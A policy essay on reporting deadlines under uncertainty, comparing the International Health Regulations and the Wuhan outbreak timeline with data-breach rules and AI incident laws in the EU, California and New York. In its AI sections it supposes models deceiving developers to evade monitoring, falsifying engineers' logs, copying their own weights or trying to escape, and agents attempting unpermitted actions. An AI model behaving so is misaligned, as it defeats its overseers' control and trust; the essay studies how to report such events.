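The IHR allow long delays even when a state is willing to notify. Article 6 gives the state 24 hours, but the clock starts only when it finishes its own assessment. A ministry that studies an outbreak for three weeks and tells WHO the next morning has met the deadline.

### Five starting points

Drafters can start a deadline at any of five moments. The first is the event itself. The second is detection, when a nurse or a laboratory technician first notices something. The third is awareness, when the office that has to notify hears about it. The fourth is when that office reasonably believes that the event meets the trigger for notification but has not finished its enquiries. The last is when the assessment is complete.

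Days can pass between the steps from the first case to a completed assessment. In the invented pneumonia cluster in state A, suppose the first patient arrives on day 0 and a ward doctor notices the pattern on day 10, a Thursday. The provincial office passes the report to the ministry after the weekend, on day 14. On day 16 the ministry's epidemiologist concludes that the illness probably spreads between people. The ministry still waits for a laboratory result and the trade ministry's consent, and it completes its assessment on day 21.

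| A 24-hour deadline that runs from | Ends on | Who controls the start |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Day 1 | Nobody |
| Detection | Day 11 | The hospital |
| The ministry's awareness | Day 15 | The province, which forwards the report |
| Reasonable belief | Day 17 | The ministry's epidemiologist |
| Completed assessment | Day 22 | The ministry |

Nobody could meet a deadline that ran from the start of a disease outbreak, because on day 1 there is only one sick patient and no reason for alarm. Operators usually notice nuclear accidents at once, so the Early Notification Convention can require notice "forthwith".

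Outsiders can check a deadline that runs from awareness, because the province's report is dated. Reasonable belief is harder to date, but an investigator can read the file and judge when a sensible official would have formed it. A 2022 US act on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure gives the operator 72 hours to report after it "reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred, although the duty takes effect only through an implementing rule. If the deadline runs from a completed assessment, the ministry can choose when it starts, because the ministry dates the assessment.

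The clock starts earlier for the IHR's weaker duty, in Article 9, to report risks found *outside* a state's own territory. The state has 24 hours from when it receives the evidence. State B would therefore have a day to report an infected van driver from A, while A's own 24 hours would not start until it had assessed the outbreak that infected him, however long that took.

### Forty-eight hours to assess

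The regulations specify how long assessment should take only in Annex 1. Each state must develop and maintain the capacity "to assess all reports of urgent events within 48 hours", and then to notify WHO immediately if the event is notifiable. A duty to have this capacity is not quite a duty to use it every time. A state that takes longer than 48 hours to assess one report therefore does not necessarily breach the duty.

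Commentators describe the 48 hours differently. *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the global response at the request of WHO's member states, treats them as a deadline for states. Patel and George's *Updating the International Health Regulations* (2021) describes an obligation to be able to assess events in that time, which is closer to the text. A state that had this capacity and never used it would still struggle to defend itself, since Article 6 says that states "shall assess" events in their territory. But anyone complaining on that ground could not identify the day the breach began.

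Even if the 48 hours were a deadline, it would leave gaps. It applies only to reports of urgent events, so if a provincial official decides that a cluster is not urgent, national authorities have nothing to assess. Many states also lack the staff. According to Patel and George, the most recent survey of compliance showed that two thirds of states failed to meet their Annex 1 obligations, and only 64 of 194 had the required surveillance, laboratory and data services in 2014. These figures come largely from states' self-assessments, which critics consider unreliable. Patel and George attribute the shortfall mainly to a lack of money in poorer countries, not to indifference.

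### The proposal for a deadline in Article 6

In 2022 WHO's members invited proposals to amend the IHR. WHO's *Article-by-Article compilation of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023) shows that India, New Zealand and the United States wanted states to assess an event "within 48 hours of the National IHR Focal Point receiving the relevant information". States would then have had 24 hours to notify, making 72 hours in all. State A's last day for notifying would have moved from day 22 to day 17.

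Russia and Malaysia proposed almost the same limit, but their 48 hours would have started when the focal point received "information about the event". This is stricter than starting the clock when relevant information arrives, because an official who wants more time can argue that the relevant information, such as a laboratory result, has not come in yet.

Neither version would have forced a state to notify. An assessor who was still unsure after 47 hours could have answered "no" to the Annex 2 questions and closed the file. A proposal from Japan would have partly dealt with this by requiring a state with too little information to complete Annex 2 to consult WHO within 72 hours of the focal point receiving the information. By the third day, the two proposals together would have required a state to notify, consult, or record a decision that the event did not meet the trigger, so it could not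 lawfully have stayed silent because the facts were unclear.

The World Health Assembly adopted neither deadline. In the 2024 text that WHO sent to governments, Article 6 still gives states 24 hours after assessment to notify WHO and sets no limit on the assessment itself. Japan's proposal became advice that states "should" consult WHO "in a timely manner". The 48 hours remain in Annex 1.

The amended text gives no reasons. One likely reason is that many states lacked the staff to meet a firm limit on public holidays and would have been in breach. Annex 1 instead gives them years to build up their staff. Governments may also have disliked giving outsiders a fixed deadline to accuse them of missing. The United States, which had sponsored the limit, later rejected the amended regulations.

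### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

COVID-19 is the obvious case for testing whether a deadline would have mattered. The table follows the chronology of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response and adds the IHR duties that applied at each step.

| Date | Who knew what | Duty under the IHR |
|---|---|---|
| Late December | Wuhan clinicians see clusters of unusual pneumonia. Commercial sequencing detects signs of a new SARS-like coronavirus. The clinicians tell local health authorities. | Report upwards immediately (Annex 1) |
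| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin. | Assess at once and, if urgent, tell the national level (Annex 1) |
| 31 December | The Chinese press reports on one notice. The commission announces 27 cases. WHO learns of the outbreak. | China must assess the event (Article 6), with no deadline |
| 1 January | WHO's regional office asks China for information. | None with a deadline |
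| 2 January | The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequences almost the entire genome. | Provide all relevant information on an unusual event (Article 7) |
| 3 January | The regional office requests verification. China's health commission briefs WHO on 44 cases. | Reply within 24 hours (Article 10) |
| 11 January | A complete genome from a Shanghai laboratory becomes public. | Send further information (Articles 6 and 10), with no deadline |
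| 16 January | WHO receives a more complete list of cases. | The same |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm on television that the virus spreads between people. | The same |

The duty to assess arose on 30 December at the latest, and probably a few days earlier. By then city officials knew of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia, and a laboratory had found something that resembled SARS. The answer to at least two of the Annex 2 questions was clearly yes. The chronology does not establish when the national focal point first heard of the cluster, so it cannot be used to work out how long the province or the city held the information back.

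If the 48-hour limit had been in Article 6 and the focal point learned of the cluster from the public bulletin on 31 December, China would have had until 2 January to assess it and until 3 January to notify. The briefing took place on 3 January. If the city's knowledge on 30 December had counted as China's, the deadline for notifying would have been 2 January. Even then, the limit would have brought the first official information forward by only a day. It would have made more difference if the focal point had heard well before the end of December, but nobody has produced a date for that.

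Answering WHO's questions is legally different from notifying it unprompted. In the panel's chronology, the information Beijing gave on 3 January was an answer to WHO's questions, and Beijing had not notified WHO on its own initiative before then. WHO had already found out about the outbreak by other means.

The longer delay came afterwards. According to the panel, there were signs by the end of December that the disease was likely to be spreading between people, although the evidence was not definitive. Public confirmation came on 20 January, along with the news that health workers were among the infected. During those three weeks WHO needed to know the "conditions affecting the spread of the disease". Article 6 requires a state to keep sending this information after it notifies, and Article 10 requires the same kind of information after a request for verification, but neither sets a time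 limit for it. The same weakness applies to the genome. The first public sequence appeared nine days after the Wuhan institute had a near-complete one.

Reported cases rose from 27 on 31 December to 830 on 23 January, when Wuhan locked down, doubling roughly every 4.7 days. At that rate, a week's delay means nearly three times as many cases. The true rate may have been lower, because some of the growth reflects better testing. Chinese scientists had a reagent for the virus only from 10 January.

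The panel also criticised WHO for warning only that human-to-human transmission was possible. It said WHO could have told countries to assume that transmission was occurring, and that this should be the starting assumption for a new respiratory pathogen until evidence shows otherwise. The panel called the IHR "a conservative instrument" that holds back rapid action. According to The Journal (2021), the panel had already concluded in a January 2021 report that China and WHO could both have acted faster.

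A separate group, the IHR Review Committee, examined how the regulations had worked and reported its findings to the World Health Assembly in WHO's *Report of the Review Committee* (2021). Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19* reports that the committee found compliance inadequate, partly because the rules lacked "teeth". The Independent Panel was more concerned with speed. The two diagnoses are complementary, because a faster rule without consequences would have changed little about the three weeks in January.

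### Where the days go

The best long series of reporting delays that I would trust is fairly old.

Emily Chan and colleagues, in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (2010), analysed WHO's public outbreak reports from 1996 to 2009. Over that period, the median time from the estimated start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from 29.5 days to 13.5, and the median time to the first public communication fell from 40 days to 19. The data include only outbreaks that WHO chose to publish, and public communication is not the same as notification. Still, most of the delay came before anyone had discovered the outbreak, when no legal deadline could have applied.

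People cause the rest of the delay, and a survey of focal points by Packer and colleagues shows where. They ran it in October and November 2019, a few weeks before the first cases in Wuhan.

Some delay arises below the national level or in other ministries, where officials may hold a report back because they fear blame, as in Guangdong in 2003, or don't know whom to tell. Only 55 per cent of focal points believed that most or all of their colleagues in other relevant ministries knew how and when to contact them. More than one in ten had no procedures for timely communication with those ministries.

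Officials add to the delay when they wait for a confirmed laboratory result. Waiting often makes medical sense because treatment depends on the cause, but a duty to notify events that "may" cause harm across borders does not require officials to identify the microbe first. In Wuhan, clinicians had an early laboratory signal, and the longest-lasting uncertainty was about how the disease spread, which more sequencing could not have resolved.

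Many focal points must then get the consent of other ministries before they can notify. In the survey, 41 per cent said that a lack of authority to notify affected their timing, and another 41 per cent cited political difficulties. The committee that reviewed the Ebola response had already found that many focal points lacked the authority to do their job. During the negotiations on the amendments, Russia and Malaysia proposed national laws that would give focal points authority and resources. The 2024 text instead creates a National IHR Authority in each state to coordinate implementation, and asks states to adjust their laws "as appropriate". It does not give focal points the power to notify without the consent of others.

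Finally, an office can hear of an event, for example by email, and ask the province for more details without opening a formal assessment. The 24 hours then never begin, and there is no decision against notifying for anyone to criticise later. This may be one reason why only 5 per cent of focal points recalled ever deciding against notifying.

Packer and colleagues also asked how long notification usually takes once the state has decided that an event is notifiable. Of the respondents, 69 per cent said 24 to 48 hours and 28 per cent said 48 to 72. At least 28 per cent therefore reported that they usually miss the 24-hour deadline, which is the one firm limit in the process. The share could be as high as 97 per cent, but the first group probably includes some offices that notify within a day, so the survey can't show how many are late. WHO had commissioned the study, so respondents' willingness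 to report these delays suggests that they did not expect trouble.

### Why waiting pays

An official who notifies today may be wrong, and a false alarm harms the state at once. After a week the official will know more, and the state can still notify if the cluster turns out to be serious. If it turns out to be harmless, the state has lost nothing by waiting.

The invented state from the previous section gains 50 from a true warning and loses 40 to restrictions whenever it notifies. Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance that the event is serious, and that waiting a week for the laboratory result destroys a tenth of the warning's value. For the state, notifying today is worth 0.15 × 50 − 40, or −32.5. Waiting and notifying only if the event is real is worth 0.15 × (45 − 40), or +0.75, so waiting is better for the state. The world gains 1,000 from a true warning and loses 10 from a false alarm.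 For the world, notifying today is worth 141.5 and waiting is worth 135, so notifying today is better.

Even a government that has no intention of hiding anything is therefore tempted to wait. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response described the same attitude in countries that were slow to respond in February 2020, when "wait and see" seemed less burdensome than acting on an uncertain threat. Those governments were deciding whether to protect themselves rather than whether to warn others. If anything, this strengthens the point, because they waited even though they would have benefited from acting.

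A penalty for lateness would change the calculation only if it were very large. In the example, the state would need to expect a loss of about 222 after a late report of a real event, more than five times the cost of the restrictions. The IHR contain no such penalty. The 2024 amendments set up a committee of all the parties to oversee implementation and require it to work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" manner.

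Penalties for lateness also give a ministry that is already late a new reason to stay silent and hope the event is not discovered, because notifying would mean admitting an offence. A workable penalty would have to be much lighter for a late report than for an event that outsiders discover.

Confidential first reports reduce the incentive to wait. If the first report lowers the state's payoff by only 2, and restrictions follow only when the event proves real, notifying today is worth −0.5 and waiting is worth +0.45. The state still prefers to wait, but an expected loss of about 6 is now enough to make it notify today.

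### Asking before the state reports

Article 9 lets WHO use reports from other sources without waiting for a state to notify it. If WHO asks the state to verify a report, Article 10 gives the state 24 hours to answer. The 24 hours start with WHO's request, so the state cannot delay the deadline by prolonging its own assessment.

The procedure worked quite well at first in Wuhan. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December by three routes. Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control noticed media reports and wrote to WHO through the IHR reporting system. WHO's surveillance system for open sources picked up a machine-translated press article on ProMED, a website on emerging diseases. WHO's office in China saw Wuhan's bulletin and told the regional office. China briefed WHO on 3 January, and WHO alerted all governments on 5 January.

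The procedure also has clear limits. The state can satisfy part of the duty by acknowledging the request, and it doesn't have to investigate before it replies. There is no deadline for the further information that Article 6 describes. WHO has no deadline for requesting verification either, and in Wuhan three days passed between the first signal and its formal request. The procedure also depends on WHO hearing a rumour. The first public traces of the Wuhan outbreak came from a notice that the city sent to its hospitals, which journalists obtained within a day. In a country where the press is afraid to report, or a remote district with no press, WHO may have nothing to ask about.

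The United States' proposals in the WHO compilation would have tightened almost every step. WHO would have had 24 hours to request verification and would no longer have had to consult the state before acting on a report. A state that did not accept WHO's offer of collaboration within 48 hours would have been treated as refusing it, and WHO would then have had to share what it knew with other governments where the size of the risk justified it. Under the adopted text, WHO must still consult the state and seek verification before acting on a report. The one change that survived in part is that WHO "should", rather than "may", share the information when a state refuses collaboration, while still taking the state's views into account.

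The argument for the American version is that a government should not benefit from staying silent. But an unverified rumour can do as much damage as a true report, and a government may become less willing to talk to WHO if it expects WHO to publish rumours. Thailand confirmed a case on 13 January and Japan reported one on 16 January, so by then other governments had evidence that did not depend on China.

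### Deadlines for data breaches and cyber incidents

Companies that suffer a data breach face much the same difficulty as a health ministry. They learn of something odd, don't know how bad it is, and lose customers if they announce it. Legislators have set different rules for when they must report.

| Rule | Clock starts with | First deadline | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHR, Article 6 | Completed assessment | 24 hours | Further facts, no deadline |
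| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Awareness of a breach | 72 hours "where feasible" | Missing facts in phases |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning | Fuller notification by 72 hours, final report a month after that |
| US securities rule of 2023 | A finding that the incident is material | Four business days | An amended filing |

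Under the GDPR, a company that takes longer than 72 hours to notify a breach must explain why. It need not notify one that is unlikely to put people at risk, but it must record every breach so that the regulator can check. The EU's data protection authorities treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. They allow a short investigation first, so some assessment can still happen before the 72 hours start. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to breaches likely to pose a high risk.

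NIS2 comes closest to a full system of staged reports, in which companies send a short early warning first and fuller reports as they learn more. The early warning says, where applicable, whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The company can leave its assessment of severity until the 72-hour notification. An incident is significant if it has caused *or is capable of causing* severe disruption or financial loss, so the duty covers events that may cause harm, and the clock starts early. The weak point is that the company has to make some judgement about whether an incident is significant before it can be aware of a significant incident.

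The American rule resembles Article 6 most. A listed company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Because a company could postpone the deadline by postponing that decision, the Securities and Exchange Commission requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay after discovery". One of the Commission's examples of unreasonable delay is a board committee deliberately putting off its meeting beyond the normal time. Article 6 has no comparable requirement for the assessment, so the American rule is better in that respect. But the rule exists to inform investors, who can tolerate some delay better than a hospital across the border can and who would also be harmed by an early but wrong announcement. Its clock is therefore a poor model for warnings that people need to protect themselves.

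### Outer limits and deemed awareness

An early warning under the IHR could follow the European pattern. On day 15, State A would tell WHO that it had eleven unexplained cases, two of them in nurses, and that it was still investigating. It would send the Annex 2 answers two days later. State A would have little to lose if WHO kept the warning confidential, and WHO could compare the cluster with reports from elsewhere. However, WHO would receive more messages about events that turn out not to be serious, and a small ministry that may struggle to write one report would have to write two.

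A deadline for the assessment would complement this by giving WHO a date on which to ask what the state had decided, and the focal point an argument against a ministry that was slow to clear the notification. It would not improve the decision itself, and if it ran from when the focal point learned of the event, it would not speed up a report still held in a provincial office.

Deemed-awareness rules deal with that part of the delay by treating an organisation as knowing what its staff knew, or even what they should have found out. The American rule on breaches of health records counts a breach as discovered on the first day that any employee knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The GDPR has led to a similar result. In late 2018 a bug exposed private posts on Twitter, and by 3 January 2019 staff at the American parent company had recognised that it might be a reportable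 breach. They did not tell the data protection officer of the Irish subsidiary, which was legally responsible, until 7 January, and the subsidiary notified the Irish regulator the next day. The regulator held that the subsidiary should have been aware by 3 January and fined it €450,000.

International law offers some support for applying this to states. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice refused to presume that a state knows everything that happens in its territory. But it accepted indirect evidence that Albania knew about the mines, because only Albania had access to the direct evidence. It concluded that nobody could have laid them without Albania knowing, and that Albania should therefore have warned approaching ships.

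For disease, the stricter half of the idea would be unfair, because a state without laboratories would be in breach for failing to recognise an event it had no means of detecting. Counting only what officials at any level actually knew would be more reasonable. In state A, the clock would then start when the province received the hospital's report, on day 10 instead of day 14. In Wuhan, it would have started no later than 30 December. Local officials might respond by asking doctors to telephone instead of writing, so the rule would need to protect doctors who put their concerns in writing.

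## What current AI rules require to be reported under uncertainty

Existing AI laws require companies, not states, to report certain events, and the reports go to domestic authorities. In the EU, California and New York, a developer's duty to report in most cases begins only after someone has died, been injured or suffered a loss.

| Rule | Reportable event | Words for probability | Clock | Recipient |
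|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incident, which means that harm has happened | Causal link or the "reasonable likelihood" of one | Immediately once the link is established or likely, and at most 15 days from awareness (10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure) | Market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most powerful general-purpose models) | Serious incident | None | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
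| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Company establishes, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was a cause | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness that the model was involved | AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | "Materially increased catastrophic risk", for deception by a model only | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
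| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

Illinois has a law of its own, SB 315, so a developer may owe several states a report on the same event.

### Uncertainty about the cause

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug and a nurse notices in time, the error could easily have killed the patient, but it is not a serious incident because it did not lead to any of these harms.

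Article 73 does allow for uncertainty about whether a system caused harm that has already happened. A company that provides a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or the "reasonable likelihood" of such a link. The uncertainty might be whether the software contributed to a patient's death. The word "may" in the International Health Regulations (IHR) concerns uncertainty about the future, for which Article 73 makes no such allowance.

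The EU AI Act's reporting deadlines are better designed than those in the IHR. A company must report immediately after it finds a likely link between its AI system and the incident, and normally no later than 15 days after it became aware of the incident. This gives it time to assess the incident without letting it delay indefinitely. The limit is ten days for a death, which the company must report as soon as it suspects a causal link, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The company may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

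The European Commission's 2021 proposal had a wider definition, covering any incident that "leads, might have led or might lead" to the listed harms, which would have included the nurse's discovery. The final AI Act omits the two "might" phrases. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which still applies, has almost the same wording as the proposal. A maker of insulin pumps in the EU must therefore report some failures that could have killed a patient, while under the AI Act's incident rule the provider of a high-risk AI system has to report only those that did harm.

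The AI Act partly fills this gap through product safety law. Under Article 20, a provider that learns that its high-risk system "presents a risk" must immediately investigate and inform the authorities. EU law treats a product as presenting a risk if it could harm people's health or safety to more than a reasonable and acceptable degree. Article 26 places a similar duty on a deployer, such as the hospital, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may result in such a risk. Possible harm is enough to trigger both duties, but they cover defects in products already in use and would not obviously reach an experimental model that misbehaves inside a laboratory.

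None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The EU's Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review. The first date applies to systems in listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the second to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the high-risk requirements, but it covers no systems until the Act's classification of high-risk systems takes effect, so in practice it starts on the same dates.

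### The most powerful models in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information about them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The article sets no deadline in days. It uses the Act's definition of a serious incident, so it too covers only incidents that led to harm.

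The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, sets specific deadlines for reporting. A company can sign it to show that it complies with the Act, or show this another way. Signatories send a first report within two days if their model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death and within 15 for the other harms. They update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

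The five-day category includes the exfiltration of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, whether a thief copies them or the model copies itself. On the day of the theft, nobody outside the company has been injured, but the thief can now run the model without the developer's safeguards. Because the Code lists the theft itself, the event is reportable for what it may lead to, and nobody has to estimate how likely that harm is. This is similar to the IHR's short list of diseases, where the drafters judged the danger in advance.

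Under the Code, a company has reason to re-examine its own safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable, but a near miss does not in itself start any of the four deadlines. Because the Code is voluntary, a company that has not signed it has only the vaguer duty in Article 55. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

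- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

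The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a certain kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

Only the item on deception covers an event that has not yet harmed anyone. A developer that finds its model falsifying the logs its engineers rely on may have to report this, even if no one outside the company has noticed. But the behaviour must *demonstrate* a materially increased risk, and the developer judges whether it does. Two developers could disagree about the same falsified log as sharply as the two assessors of the pneumonia cluster did, and one that decided not to report would not have to give anyone a written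 explanation.

The EU Code and SB 53 treat the theft of model weights very differently. Suppose a thief copies the weights of a leading model on a Monday, and by Friday nobody has used the copy. A signatory of the EU Code must report the theft within five days. Under SB 53, there is no duty to report it until it results in a death or an injury, when a warning is much less useful. Yet SB 53 would require a report of a loss of control that slightly injured one person. This is nearly the reverse of the International Law Commission's approach, which accepts a low probability of harm where the possible harm is disastrous.

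The 24-hour deadline is less forward-looking than it appears. It applies only when an event already qualifies as a critical safety incident and "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that is about to shut down a hospital's power poses that risk, but if it has not hurt anyone or deceived its developer, the event does not qualify as a critical safety incident.

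SB 53 also has a slower reporting route for risks that have not materialised. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. A government can learn about a worrying trend this way, but it would need luck to learn about a particular event in time to warn anybody.

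The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a wider definition. It covered theft or escape of a model's weights, autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, and critical failures of controls, provided that the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The stolen weights would probably have met that test on the Monday. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with an agreement to amend it, and amendments in early 2026 replaced this definition with one modelled on California's. Both the EU and New York considered rules on events that might cause harm and then adopted narrower ones.

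New York kept a much shorter deadline than California, 72 hours instead of 15 days. The original act counted the 72 hours from when the developer learned of the incident, or of facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred. The governor's announcement described the agreed deadline as 72 hours from *determining* that an incident occurred. This wording is closer to Article 6 of the IHR, and it gives a developer more time if it is slow to reach a determination.

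There are good reasons for narrow definitions. A company can tell whether someone has died more easily than whether a risk has materially increased, and a wrong answer can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeated violations in New York. A vague duty with a large fine encourages companies to report everything, as some banks do. But with narrow definitions, the first compulsory report of the most serious events may arrive after the catastrophe that reporting was supposed to help prevent.

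### Incidents and hazards

In May 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, published definitions that distinguish AI incidents from AI hazards. An **AI incident** is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harms are much like those in the AI Act: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An **AI hazard** is an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "could plausibly lead to" an incident. The excessive dose that the nurse caught and the stolen weights are both hazards.

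The OECD also defined more serious grades of incident and hazard. A serious incident involves death or grave harm of the other kinds, and a serious hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. The definitions are not binding. The OECD intended them to help governments count the same things, and its monitor uses them to sort news reports. A legislator who wanted a "may" trigger for AI could still use the hazard definitions.

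Copying the general definition of a hazard into law would produce far too many reports. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and its monitoring finds that in one task out of 10,000 an agent tries to do something it isn't permitted to do. Each attempt could plausibly lead to harm to someone's property. The company would then have to file 100 reports a day, or about 3,000 a month. WHO's trained staff sift about 7,000 signals a month for the whole world. The company's figures are invented, but real ones would have to be far lower before any AI regulator could read every report.

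A duty limited to serious hazards would be more manageable. If one in 1,000 of those attempts could plausibly lead to deaths or a major disruption, the company would send about three reports a month. As with the treaties, the main limit on what must be reported is the severity of the possible harm.

The word "circumstance" would also cause trouble. Notification rules work with events, but a known weakness in a widely used model is a circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm for as long as it exists, so nobody can say on which day a reporting deadline should start. It is also unclear whether dangers that have passed must be reported. Once the nurse has corrected the dose, that error can no longer lead to harm, and a company could argue that no hazard remains to report. The medical device rule avoids this argument by including what "might have led" to harm.

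A duty to report is harder to enforce for hazards than for incidents. When someone dies, the family, a hospital or perhaps a lawyer can alert the authorities if the company does not. If a model tries to copy itself and a monitoring system stops it, often only the company knows. A duty to report hazards would therefore depend more than a duty to report harm on inspections, protected whistleblowers, or some benefit for companies that report.

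### From the company to a foreign government

Even with a perfect definition, none of these laws would require anyone to tell the other country. A Californian company reports to an emergency office in Sacramento. That office may pass the report to the federal government, after weighing trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, but does not have to. The federal government would then have to decide whether to tell, say, Japan.

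In the EU, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, so a report made in Portugal reaches an institution that acts for 27 states. Sharing beyond the EU is optional. Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements, but does not require it. Article 73 also does not address harm outside the EU, because reports go to the member state where the incident occurred. If a system sold in both France and Kenya kills someone in Nairobi, Article 73 designates no member state to receive the report.

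The closest thing to a treaty duty to notify is in the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Its parties are to exchange relevant information, "as appropriate", on aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This provision sets no deadline and does not refer to particular events.

Two policy researchers, Lee and Hedlin, wrote in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* in October 2026 that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Two bills that would change this, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The accord on superintelligence that companies signed at the White House commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to telling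 a regulator about them, and it sets no deadlines. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is developing ways for the government to receive reports of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, but it isn't a regulator, and somebody else would have to make its recommendations binding.

General laws on cyber incidents do not close the gap. The American act on critical infrastructure, mentioned earlier, and the rules that China's Cyberspace Administration brought into force in November 2025 require the organisation whose network was affected to report. A hospital that reports an intrusion may not know that an AI agent was responsible, and the agent's developer, which may have the logs, does not have to report under these laws.

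China's government has more power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin doubt that it could use this power quickly. The Cyberspace Administration shares supervision with the industry ministry, the science ministry, the state planning commission and others, and no central body is responsible for AI safety. Many of the people with the most technical experience work in private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or inspect its internal records. So an official with the authority to ask for a report may not be able to judge it. Funding is a similar problem in Washington, where the main federal body for testing AI has $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Lee and Hedlin conclude that neither country's leading companies currently provide the information that a channel between the two governments would need.

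The chain loses information at each step. Suppose companies report 80 per cent of serious events to a domestic authority, the authority passes 80 per cent of those to the part of government that deals with foreign states, and that office notifies the other country of 80 per cent of what it receives. The other country then hears of about half of the serious events. These rates are too high for the United States, where the first two steps are partly voluntary.

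Governments can also learn of an incident in other ways. The victim may complain, a journalist may ask about it, or an intelligence service may already know. Sweden learned of Chernobyl from its own radiation monitors. An intrusion by a foreign AI agent may similarly leave a trace in the victim's systems, but if a model is stolen from a foreign laboratory, or tries and fails to escape from one, outsiders have nothing to measure.

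### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to build the only bilateral arrangement meant to carry warnings about AI between governments. On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism". An Associated Press story in Newsday, *Bessent* (2026), described it as covering AI incidents that could affect national security. The word "could" would mean that a possible effect is enough to trigger notification, but it is the news agency's wording, not a quotation.

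Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington four days later. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term the Trump administration now uses in place of AI. The fact sheet does not define an incident. China's foreign ministry calls the accompanying talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference in terms could matter if one side ever argued that the channel was only for exceptionally advanced systems.

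Bessent described a direct channel through which either nation can promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Reuters' report on the speech, published in The Straits Times as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), also describes the channel as agreed but not yet set up. The public statements leave most of the six parts of a trigger unspecified.

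| Part of the trigger | What the American statements provide |
|---|---|
| Event | An "SI incident", undefined |
| Probability | Nothing, apart from the press agency's "could" |
| Severity | "Serious", undefined |
| Place | Incidents involving the notifying state's own models, wherever they happen |
| Clock | "Promptly" |
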